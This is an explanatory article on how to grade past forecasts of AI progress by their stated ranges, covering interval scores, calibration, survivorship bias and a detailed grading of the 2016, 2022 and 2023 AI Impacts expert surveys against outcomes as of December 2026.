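# Did past AI forecasts contain what actually happened? Expert surveys, tournaments, markets and scenarios graded on their stated ranges

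## How to tell whether a forecast contained the outcome

Since the mid-2010s, researchers, professional forecasters and users of prediction platforms have published forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and by when. Some give only one number or year, but many add a range, a probability distribution or a set of alternative futures, since hardly anyone claims to know the exact year in which AI will gain a given ability. Readers can later check how close the best guess came to the outcome. They can also check whether the outcome fell within what the forecaster considered plausible, and a forecast can pass one of these checks while failing the other.

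Two forecasts about MATH show the difference. MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of mathematics contest problems on which researchers score AI systems. In July 2022 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted the highest score any system would reach on it by 30 June 2023. His best guess, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), was about 73%, three or four points above the actual 69.6%. But he had published a whole distribution, and in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) he found the result at its 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. A year before Steinhardt's forecast, the paid forecasters of the platform Hypermind had guessed 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual 50.3% lay in the far right tail of their distribution.

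A *range* is the interval a forecaster gives for an unknown number or date, along with a probability, the *stated level*, that the interval contains the truth. Most ranges are central, meaning the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the range, so an 80% range runs from the 10th percentile of the forecaster's distribution to the 90th. The *point forecast* is the single best guess, usually the median. *Coverage* is the share of ranges that contained the outcome. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain about 80% of outcomes is well calibrated, while one whose 80% ranges contain only 60% is overconfident, because the ranges are too narrow. If we know the outcome's percentile in the forecaster's distribution, we can work out whether a central range at any stated level contained it. For example, an outcome at the 41st percentile lies inside any central range with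 a stated level above 18%, because the 18% range runs from the 41st percentile to the 59th.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 language models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the world's silver supply deficit in 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained 79.1% of the answers, and DeepSeek v3.2's ranges contained 61.5%. With so many questions, luck should move coverage by only about a percentage point, so the ranges were clearly too narrow.

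Grading a forecast also requires a *resolution*, a ruling on what the outcome was, which can affect the grade as much as the forecast itself. Steinhardt's figure of 69.6% excludes a technique that would have added about ten points, because its developers had trained on data that the question's rules did not allow. With the higher figure, the outcome would have fallen on the other side of the forecast's median.

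### Why width has to count

Coverage alone is easy to game. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a forecaster who always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" achieves perfect coverage. A forecaster can also look calibrated at 80% by giving an infinite range on four questions out of five and an absurdly narrow one on the fifth. Coverage is then almost exactly 80%, even though the ranges are uninformative.

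Forecasts are therefore also judged on *sharpness*, meaning how narrow their ranges are. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. They made the case with imaginary weather forecasters. Each day nature draws a number μ, the current state of the atmosphere, and the day's weather varies around μ with a variance of 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and centres the forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and issues the same long-run distribution every day, centred on zero with a variance of 2. Both are calibrated, since their 80% ranges contain 80% of outcomes. But the ideal forecaster's range is 2.56 units wide, compared with 3.62 for the climatological forecaster, and only the ideal forecaster's range is specific to the day being forecast.

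To rank the two, a grader needs a measure that combines width with misses. The standard choice is the *interval score*, in which lower is better:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome lies outside the range

Here α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the range, so α = 0.2 for an 80% range and the multiplier is 10. If the outcome lies inside the range, the score is just the width. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 to 60 as an 80% range for a benchmark score. If the result is 55, the interval score is 20. If the result is 75, it lies 15 points outside the range and the interval score is 20 + 10 × 15 = 170. A more cautious forecaster who said 20 to 90 scores 70 in both cases. The cautious range gets a lower, and therefore better, score only when the result lies more than five points outside the narrow one, since 20 + 10 × 5 = 70.

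The multiplier is set so that honest ranges score best. Suppose the first forecaster moves the upper end of the range from 60 to 61. The extra width adds a certain penalty of one point, but it avoids a penalty of ten points whenever the result is 61 or more. These balance when the chance of such a result is one in ten, so the forecaster does best to put the upper end at their honest 90th percentile. The same argument puts the lower end at the 10th. Statisticians call a score *proper* when forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Other proper scores for central ranges exist, but *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) showed that the interval score is the only choice under some natural conditions, one of which is that adding the same amount to the range and the outcome leaves the score unchanged.

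A fair comparison of these scores uses ranges of the same stated level, or a fixed mixture of levels, as in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020). The score multiplies the size of a miss by 4 for a 50% range and by 20 for a 90% range, so a 15-point miss adds 60 points in one case and 300 in the other. A forecaster who honestly thinks every value from 0 to 100 equally likely can expect to score 90 with an 80% range and 95 with a 90% range, despite knowing the same amount in both cases. For quantities that run from single digits to billions, Qin and Andriushchenko apply the score to logarithms, so that missing by a factor of two is penalized equally at every size. On that measure GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5.4 although its coverage was slightly lower (74.6% against 75.3%), because its ranges were tighter around the right values.

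Neither coverage nor width shows whether a forecaster errs in a consistent direction. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a head forecaster who assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student always aims half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third gives too wide a spread. Every forecast is flawed, but the errors cancel and the overall coverage of their ranges is almost exactly right. A forecaster of AI who was far too slow on mathematics and far too fast on robots could have coverage that looks right for the same reason, so a grader has to record whether each missed outcome fell above or below the range.

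### Forecasts of dates

Checking whether a forecast contained the outcome is easiest when the forecast is about dates, as many AI forecasts are. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked some respondents for the years by which an event had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Logically, both sets of answers describe the same curve of probability over time, but respondents gave different curves depending on the wording, and Grace's team averaged the two.

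The 10% year and the 90% year bound an 80% range, and on any given day an event stands in one of four positions towards it:

| On the day of grading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The event happened before the 10% year | Early miss |
| The event happened between the 10% year and the 90% year | Inside |
| The 90% year passed without the event | Late miss |
| The event has not happened and the 90% year lies ahead | Undecided |

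Some forecasts can be partly graded before the outcome is known. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave it a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years. As of December 2026, HLMI does not exist, so an early miss is no longer possible, but it will take decades to find out whether HLMI arrives within the forecast range or after it.

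This delay distorts the record if a grader counts only the events that have happened. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 possible events a 10% chance of happening within three years, a 50% chance within ten years and a 90% chance within forty years. After three years about ten have happened, all early misses, so the grader would report ten failures in ten. After ten years about fifty have happened, ten of them early misses and forty inside the range. Early misses then make up a fifth of the count, although the forecaster expected them to be a tenth of all the events. There can't be any late misses for another thirty years. Anyone who starts from a list of AI's achievements and looks up the old forecasts will therefore tend to conclude that forecasters expect progress to be too slow, whether or not they do.

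Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. If a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040, and can already grade the reply, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. They found the same flaw in real test sets. In one, at least 3.8% of the questions were included only because the event had come early, and in another, at least 10% were trivial to answer given the date by which they had resolved. They recommend keeping only questions for which a grader could by now confirm any possible answer. For date forecasts, that means including every forecast whose 10% year has passed, whether or not the event has happened. If those forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of the events should have happened by their 10% year. Likewise, among forecasts whose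 50% year has passed, about half of the events should have happened by that year.

Even then, many forecasts remain ungraded. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts. The questions had horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reported that 69 of them had an unambiguous answer by June 2023.

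### Whose range, and at which level

A published range often doesn't match any individual forecaster's range. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves, which produces a wider range when respondents disagree. Suppose one respondent is sure that an event will come between 2025 and 2035, with every moment equally likely, and another is just as sure of 2055 to 2065. Their own 80% ranges are 2026 to 2034 and 2056 to 2064, but the 80% range of the averaged curve runs from 2027 to 2063. If the event comes in 2045, the group's range contains it, although both respondents thought that year impossible. Because a group's range can contain an outcome that every member's range missed, it helps to check in each case whether the uncertainty came from the individual forecasters or from disagreement between them.

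The accuracy of a group's median forecast is a poor guide to how many members' ranges contained the outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey on AI in 2025 run by the website AI Digest. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast of 40% almost matched the result of 40.7%, but just over three quarters of the individual 80% ranges contained the result. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the median was seven points too high, yet 87.0% of the individual ranges contained the result.

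Survey reports also contain bands that look like forecast ranges but aren't. Grace and colleagues drew a 95% band around their average curve for HLMI. It shows how far the average might have moved if other researchers had answered, and it would shrink towards zero in a large enough survey, however unsure the respondents were. Outcomes therefore shouldn't be graded against it. Sampling error can be large. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up survey in which a small panel's 50% year for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. The bars that Grace and colleagues drew for narrower milestones, such as driving a truck, do show the respondents' own uncertainty. But they are 50% ranges, running from the 25% year to the 75% year, so if the respondents were well calibrated, half of the outcomes should fall outside them.

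The stated level matters just as much when someone reports that forecasters "gave only a 9% chance" to what happened. Suppose they gave a 9% chance to a score of 70 or more, and the score is exactly 70. A central 80% range leaves a 10% chance above its upper end, so 70 falls just outside it. A central 90% range leaves only 5% above, so it contains 70. Whether the same forecast "contained the outcome" therefore depends on which range the grader picked. In either case, the forecasters had not ruled the result out. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven. If a grader records both this result and one at the 99.9th percentile as a "miss", readers can't see that the forecasters considered the second far less likely.

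### How little a few questions prove

Even well-calibrated 80% ranges miss a fifth of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster and a single hit is weaker evidence in favour. Ten questions give better evidence, but it is still limited. If ten 80% ranges are well calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the chance that five or fewer contain the truth is about 3%, so that result would be reason for suspicion. Six would not be, because six or fewer happens 12% of the time. Ten questions can also fail to reveal overconfidence, since a forecaster whose stated 80% ranges really catch 60% of outcomes will still catch eight or more out of ten about one time in six.

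AI outcomes are also far from independent, because a strong new model raises the record on many benchmarks at around the same time. GPT-4 with a short prompt set the June 2023 record on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the record on MATH. Steinhardt's MMLU forecast also held, with the result at his 66th percentile. He warned that his track record consisted of two questions, but since versions of GPT-4 set both records, it was in a sense closer to one. Epoch AI likewise found that scores on the survey's five benchmarks rise and fall together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

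If hits and misses on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5, the ten give about as much information about coverage as 1.8 independent questions. With perfect correlation, all ten ranges hold or all ten fail. The chance that five or fewer 80% ranges hold is then 20%, compared with 3% for independent questions. Adding more forecasters does not help much, because when 149 people give ranges for the same benchmark, all their ranges are tested against a single outcome.

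When many questions depend on the same event, luck can make a forecaster look better as easily as worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 who has to answer many questions about American politics in 2025, and who sees the presidential election as a coin toss. An honest forecaster hedges on every question that depends on the election. A gambler who answers them all as if one candidate had already won has an even chance of an excellent record. Someone forecasting AI can similarly assume that progress will be fast, or slow, in every area, and a dozen correct answers may then result from that one bet.

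### Forecasts without a range

Some forecasts have no range to test. Scenario sets, meaning several alternative futures published together, usually carry no probabilities. Without a stated confidence level, a grader has nothing to compare coverage with and can hardly measure whether the forecasters were overconfident.

A set of scenarios can contain the outcome in a looser sense. For anything measurable, such as spending on computer chips or a benchmark score, a grader can check whether the real value fell between the lowest and highest scenarios. The grader also has to report the width of that range with the verdict, because a set that stretches from stagnation to the end of human labour will contain nearly everything. Each value can also fall within its range even though no scenario includes that combination of values. If one scenario combines rapid technical progress with rapid economic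 change and another has both of them slow, the set omits rapid progress with slow economic change. A stricter test is whether any single scenario got the main features right together, which is probably more useful to somebody who had to plan with the set.

A grader should not add probabilities to scenarios that were published without them, and should check that any percentages next to scenarios are probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, at first presented its respondents' answers about a set of scenarios as the probability they gave each one. A critic in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that nobody had asked the respondents for probabilities, and the institute changed the wording.

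Prediction markets have the opposite problem, because they give a probability but no range. A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens by a certain date and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means roughly a 30% chance. A single outcome can't show whether that price was right, so graders have to check calibration over many contracts. About 30% of all events priced near 30 cents should happen. Twenty such contracts are too few for a precise test, since anything from three to nine events would be unremarkable. Calibration can also be gamed in the same way as coverage, because a trader who knows that 30% of all questions end in yes can quote 30% on every one. Graders therefore often add the Brier score, which penalises such uninformative answers. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

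When a market lists the same event with several deadlines, the prices form a probability distribution over dates. If "by the end of 2027" trades at 10 cents, "by the end of 2032" at 50 and "by the end of 2045" at 90, the traders have in effect given an 80% range from 2027 to 2045. A grader can treat that range like any other forecast of a date.

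## The surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group, ran nearly the same survey of machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most of the questions are about when AI will be able to do something, so graders can check the older answers against events. They can also see how far the answers moved when a new group of researchers responded.

### The 2016 survey and its first grades

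In May and June 2016 Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them responded. The questions covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 32 narrower milestones, from winning at poker to writing a bestselling novel. A milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording and the median answers.

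Each respondent saw four milestones chosen at random. As with HLMI, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, here 10, 20 and 50 years. This design kept the survey short but left few answers per milestone. For example, only 24 people judged the StarCraft milestone, so its median years probably come from about a dozen answers.

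The median answers gave AI a 10% chance of writing a good high-school history essay within 2 years (by 2018), a 50% chance within 7 years (by 2023) and a 90% chance within 15 years (by 2031). Across all the tasks, the typical 80% range, from the 10% year to the 90% year, was about 11 years wide. The narrowest range was 4 years, for playing the video game Angry Birds, and the widest was 80 years, for proving publishable theorems.

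Patrick Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached ten of them, and he was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. The researchers' answers implied about nine. He also computed their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A milestone that researchers gave a 10% chance scores 0.81 if AI reached it and 0.01 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

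The researchers scored 0.21. Stretching all their waiting times by half would have worsened the score to at least 0.26, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29, so they had the overall pace about right. The score is weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Someone who expected nine successes and gave every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. Levermore found that randomly shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, but a shuffled set is easy to beat because it gives high probabilities to the wrong milestones. His method rounded probabilities down, for example by giving a milestone a 10% chance until the year by which the researchers had given it a 50% chance. He thought this made them look somewhat worse than they were.

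The writer Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He counted the history essay as a success in 2023, the median forecast year, and otherwise agreed with Levermore's list. By his count, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside their range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at Angry Birds by 2022, but it had not.

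Alexander called the span from the 10% year to the 90% year a 90% confidence interval, but it is an 80% range, so a single miss looks even better than he suggested. However, there had been few chances to miss, because only three of the 90% years had passed by early 2023. These were for poker, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, and Angry Birds, which was the one miss. It was also too soon to compare early and late arrivals, because all the milestones that came well ahead of their median had a median of 2026, and nine others with the same median could not yet count as late.

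### The 2016 milestones in December 2026

Six more 90% years passed in the middle of 2026, so a stricter test is now possible. The table shows the median answers as calendar years. Each date falls in the middle of the year shown, or at the end of it if the answer included half a year. For milestones that AI had reached by 2023, the verdict includes Alexander's date.

| Milestone | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Verdict in December 2026 |
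|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | Inside (2019) |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Inside (2021) |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | Inside (2022) |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | Inside (2022) |
| Write simple Python code | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | Inside (2021) |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2020 | 2026 | 2033 | Inside (2022) |
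| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Inside (2022) |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Inside (2022), disputable |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Inside (2022), disputable |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | Inside (2023) |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | At the lower edge (2021), disputable |
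| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Late miss |
| Handle telephone banking | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | Late miss unless feasible by mid-2026, disputable |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Late miss unless feasible by mid-2026, disputable |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Late miss unless feasible by mid-2026, disputable |
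| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Late miss unless feasible by mid-2026, disputable |
| Match the best students in the Putnam contest | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | Early miss |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | At the lower edge, disputable |
| Decipher a new language from one parallel text | 2026 | 2036 | 2066 | Early miss only if feasible before mid-2026 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 | Early miss only if feasible before mid-2026 |
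| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 | Inside or undecided |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 2020 | 2024 | 2036 | Inside or undecided |
| Beat Go champions after as few games as they play | 2019 | 2024 | 2035 | Inside or undecided |
| Learn a new language's speech from subtitled films | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Inside or undecided |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Inside or undecided |
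| Play a random new game like a novice | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Inside or undecided |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Inside or undecided, disputable |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Inside or undecided |
| Outrun the best humans over 5 km | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Inside or undecided |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Inside or undecided |
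| Imitate a Taylor Swift song | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Inside or undecided |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Inside or undecided |

None of the last twelve milestones can be counted as a miss yet, unless the graders were wrong about the past. Both graders found them unmet in early 2023, after their 10% years, and their 90% years are 2031 or later. If a robot has since outrun the best humans over five kilometres, or AI has written a song good enough for the Top 40, that outcome is inside the range. If not, it is undecided. The graders may have been wrong about Atari. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the human reference on all 57 games of the standard test set. If those count as "all Atari games", the milestone was met more than a year before its 10% year, which would make the forecast an early miss.

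Angry Birds is a late miss even if some program has beaten the best players since, because the researchers' 90% year was 2022. The four other candidates for a late miss are harder to grade, because the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do in less than a year if it chose to, so a task can count as feasible even if no laboratory has tried it. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft 2 in 2019, but it read data from the game's interface instead of watching the screen, and it did not reliably beat the very best players. A grader who wants a public demonstration will call StarCraft a late miss, but one who takes "feasible" literally may not. Telephone banking is hard to grade because the system must annoy customers no more than human staff do, and somebody would have to measure that. Conversational AI has improved so much since 2023 that "inside" seems the likelier ruling.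 Grading the laundry task would require a timed comparison with shop employees. The one-year allowance also means that a demonstration as late as the first half of 2027 would show that the task was already feasible by mid-2026.

How overconfident the researchers look depends on these rulings. For nine milestones, the year by which the researchers gave AI a 90% chance of success has passed. AI reached four of them in time and missed Angry Birds, so the total reached in time is between four and eight. Eight would match the forecasts almost exactly. Four would be very poor, since five or more misses would happen less than once in a thousand times if the forecasts were calibrated and independent. They aren't fully independent, because three of the five milestones not clearly reached in time are video games, and researchers can lose interest in games all at once.

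The forecast that was most clearly too late concerned the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031, and their median forecast was 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student.

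The milestone for publishable theorems is harder to grade. AI systems have now solved open research problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which covers the hardest part of the milestone. But the wording also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself and to do all this routinely. If that became feasible in the second half of 2026, it came just after the 10% year, inside the range. If a laboratory could have done it a few months sooner, it came before the range began and the forecast missed. Either way, the outcome is very close to the start of a range that ran to 2106.

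One or two early misses do not show that the researchers were too cautious overall. Each of the 32 forecasts allowed a 10% chance of an early arrival, so we would expect about three early misses. Counting every disputable case (Atari, the filmed scene, theorems, the new language and the bestseller) would bring the total to six. Calibrated and independent forecasts would produce six or more about one time in ten.

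However, the candidates for late arrival are mainly games and robots, while the candidates for early arrival are mostly in mathematics. In 2016, deep learning had just mastered Go and many Atari games, so it was natural to expect the same methods to master the remaining games. Mathematics looked decades away. By 2023, Levermore had already noticed that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

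### The 2022 repeat

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 researchers responded, a rate of 17%, and that nearly all the questions were identical to those in the 2016 survey. Alexander graded the new answers and found that AI had already reached nine of the milestones, all before the median year and eight before the 10% year.

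AI had reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, and Alexander's three judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. But the 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python code and group unfamiliar images in 2025, although Alexander dates both to 2021. AI Impacts had kept these milestones so that the survey would match the 2016 version.

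Alexander tested whether the forecasting errors arose because respondents misread the questions. Somebody who is asked when AI will be able to win at poker may reasonably assume that it can't yet, and conclude that the question must mean something harder. To exclude such cases, he looked at milestones that were still open when the respondents answered. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed, and his judges ruled that it met five of them. The median forecasts for these five had been between four and ten years, much the same as for other difficult tasks. Misreading of this kind can't explain those forecasts, but respondents may have set a higher bar than the judges for, say, explaining a machine's moves to a layman. In that case, the forecasts and the grades are about different events.

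Alexander prefers another explanation, that many respondents habitually say a moderately hard task is "five to ten years away", whatever year they are asked. He compares this to Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI tend to put it about 30 years from the date of the forecast. If respondents had firm dates in mind, their median years should have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022, apart from any effect of news, whereas answers given out of habit should have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. On this explanation, the 2016 group put tasks about as many years away as the 2022 group did, but was lucky to answer when moderately hard tasks really were about six years away.

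The respondents had also changed, as only about 45 of those surveyed in 2022 had taken part in 2016. With so few answers per milestone in 2016, chance alone would have moved some medians by several years. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 follow-up survey, avoided the problem of changing respondents by recontacting earlier ones and matching the answers of 49 people across the two surveys. AI Impacts also invited earlier respondents back in 2022 for a matched comparison. A change of respondents could explain scattered movements in both directions, but it can hardly explain why the new group's forecasts were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached, unless people who joined the field in those six years were systematically more sceptical.

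The 2022 record is bad, but "eight misses in nine" overstates the failure. The nine include only milestones that have arrived, and three of those had already happened when the survey was taken, so they were not forecasts. Excluding those three leaves 29 open milestones. Six arrived within about a year, at least five of them before the year by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. Suppose respondents had given each of the 29 a 10% chance of arriving that soon, which is generous for tasks with a typical median of five years. They would then have expected about three arrivals, with about a 16% chance of five or more even if the milestones were independent. A single product accounted for five of the arrivals, so together they are little more evidence than one large surprise would be.

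The 2022 respondents also did better on the questions where the 2016 survey had been most wrong. Their median year for the Putnam contest was 2027, compared with 2051 in the 2016 survey, and their median for publishable theorems was 2037, compared with 2066. Alexander, writing before AI reached either milestone, treated these large moves only as outliers in a pattern of slipping dates. They now look like the most useful corrections in the survey. Across all tasks, though, he found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to succeed and the order in which it did. The 2022 respondents again expected AI to succeed at Angry Birds first.

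### The 2023 survey and the 13-year move

The October 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts added four publication venues, offered each respondent $50 and received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. It shows the forecast dates mostly in charts, again with bars for 50% ranges, so a grader can compare what happened with the 50% years but usually not with an 80% range.

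Seven of the tasks were new, and AI can now do several of them. The respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment website from specifications, and to download and fine-tune an open language model from a one-sentence instruction. Coding agents now do both. Another new task was to find and repair a security flaw in open-source software with more than 100,000 users, which the respondents expected within about ten years. AI systems now do this too, but human researchers often direct the work, and the question allowed no help beyond the first instruction.

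The larger errors are again in mathematics and research. An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), lists the tasks that respondents thought would take longest. They gave even odds that AI would prove publishable theorems within 22 years, by 2045, and solve a famous open problem without human help within 27 years, by 2050. AI had solved some of the most famous open problems by the end of 2026, so even on a strict view of how much people helped, little of the expected wait is left. The even-odds dates were 2035 for replicating a machine learning paper to a high standard and 2042 for carrying out a study and writing a publishable paper about it. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and a grader could reasonably rule that both have happened.

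These outcomes were misses if they came before the 10% years for their tasks. Otherwise, they were unlikely but within the range. The same method put the 10% year for HLMI 4 years away and the 50% year 24 years away. If the curves for the two mathematics tasks had a similar shape, their 10% years would be 2027 and 2028, and both outcomes would be early misses by a year or two. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that the forecasts missed by much less than the distance from the median implies. The two tasks are also a selected group. Forecasts for other slow tasks, such as installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years), can't yet be proved too optimistic.

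The 2023 survey is best known for its forecast of HLMI. The median date moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months after the 2022 survey, from 2060 to 2047, having moved by only one year in the previous six years. For a similar question about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median moved 48 years earlier.

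| Forecast by the whole group | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% year | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The wider invitation does not explain the change. Grace and colleagues found that median dates for HLMI differed by about three months between respondents from the two original conferences and those from the new venues. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. Among respondents who named years, the average fell by about 12 years with the extreme answers removed (95% margin 8 to 17). AI itself, however, had changed between the surveys, with releases including ChatGPT and GPT-4.

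A median forecast is a poor basis for planning if the time remaining until its date can shrink by a third in little over a year. Important news can justify a large revision, but forecasters with a wide range for HLMI should have allowed for progress like ChatGPT and GPT-4. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved by only two years, so anyone who had planned for an early arrival would have had less to revise. The 2016 survey's 10% year has passed without HLMI, while those from 2022 and 2023 are still in the future.

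At the start of 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed no wave of the survey after 2023. Since then, the group had published a reanalysis with new charts and open code and, in October 2025, answers to questions about its methods.

### How wording and averaging change the grade

The table of 2016 milestones uses answers from people who named years. People who gave probabilities for fixed dates usually forecast later arrival. In 2016 the median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent who was asked for the probability at 40 years said 30%. The gap was proportionally larger in 2023, when the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for people who gave probabilities. Levermore cautions that the pattern has exceptions. Across ten milestones, he found that the probability wording produced later answers for five, the same answers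 for three and earlier ones for two.

In 2023, Levermore could not grade the probability answers, because the first date they referred to was ten years after the 2016 survey. That date passed in mid-2026. AI Impacts reports that the two halves of the sample gave very different forecasts for the five possible late misses.

| Milestone | Chance by mid-2026, people who named years | Chance by mid-2026, people who gave probabilities |
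|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking | 90% | 40% |
| StarCraft | 90% | 70% |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 90% | 40% |
| Laundry | 90% | 55% |
| Angry Birds | above 90% | 90% |

If AI had reached none of these milestones by mid-2026, the respondents who named years have five late misses. Those who gave probabilities have at most one, because their 90% years for the first four milestones are still ahead. They gave telephone banking and the Atari task each a less than 50% chance of success by 2026. The two groups came from the same population and were surveyed at the same time, and only the form of the question differed.

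Respondents who got the probability wording gave both Putnam and publishable theorems a 5% chance by 2026 and a 20% chance by 2036, which puts the 10% year at around 2029. Putnam is therefore still an early miss, and the theorems are a clearer one than under the other wording.

Adding up the probabilities also gives different totals for the two wordings: 13 milestones by mid-2026 for people who gave probabilities, and about 19 for people who named years (with some interpolation between their three answers). AI had reached 11 by 2023, and the Putnam milestone brings the total to 12. If AI has also reached a few of the likelier remaining ones, such as translating text, reading aloud and imitating a pop singer, the total lies between the two forecasts. Researchers would then have predicted somewhat too little progress when asked for probabilities and somewhat too much when asked for years.

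The forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. Alexander and Levermore used the median answer to each question, while Grace and colleagues used their averaged curves, which combine both wordings. For the history essay, which Alexander counted as a bullseye, the median answer was 7 years but the averaged curve gives 9.6, which moves the forecast from 2023 to 2026. For beating Go champions after playing only as many games as they do, the forecast rises from 8.5 years to 17.6. The individual curves are gamma distributions that begin at the date of the survey, so they can't place a milestone in the past even if every respondent believes AI has already reached it.

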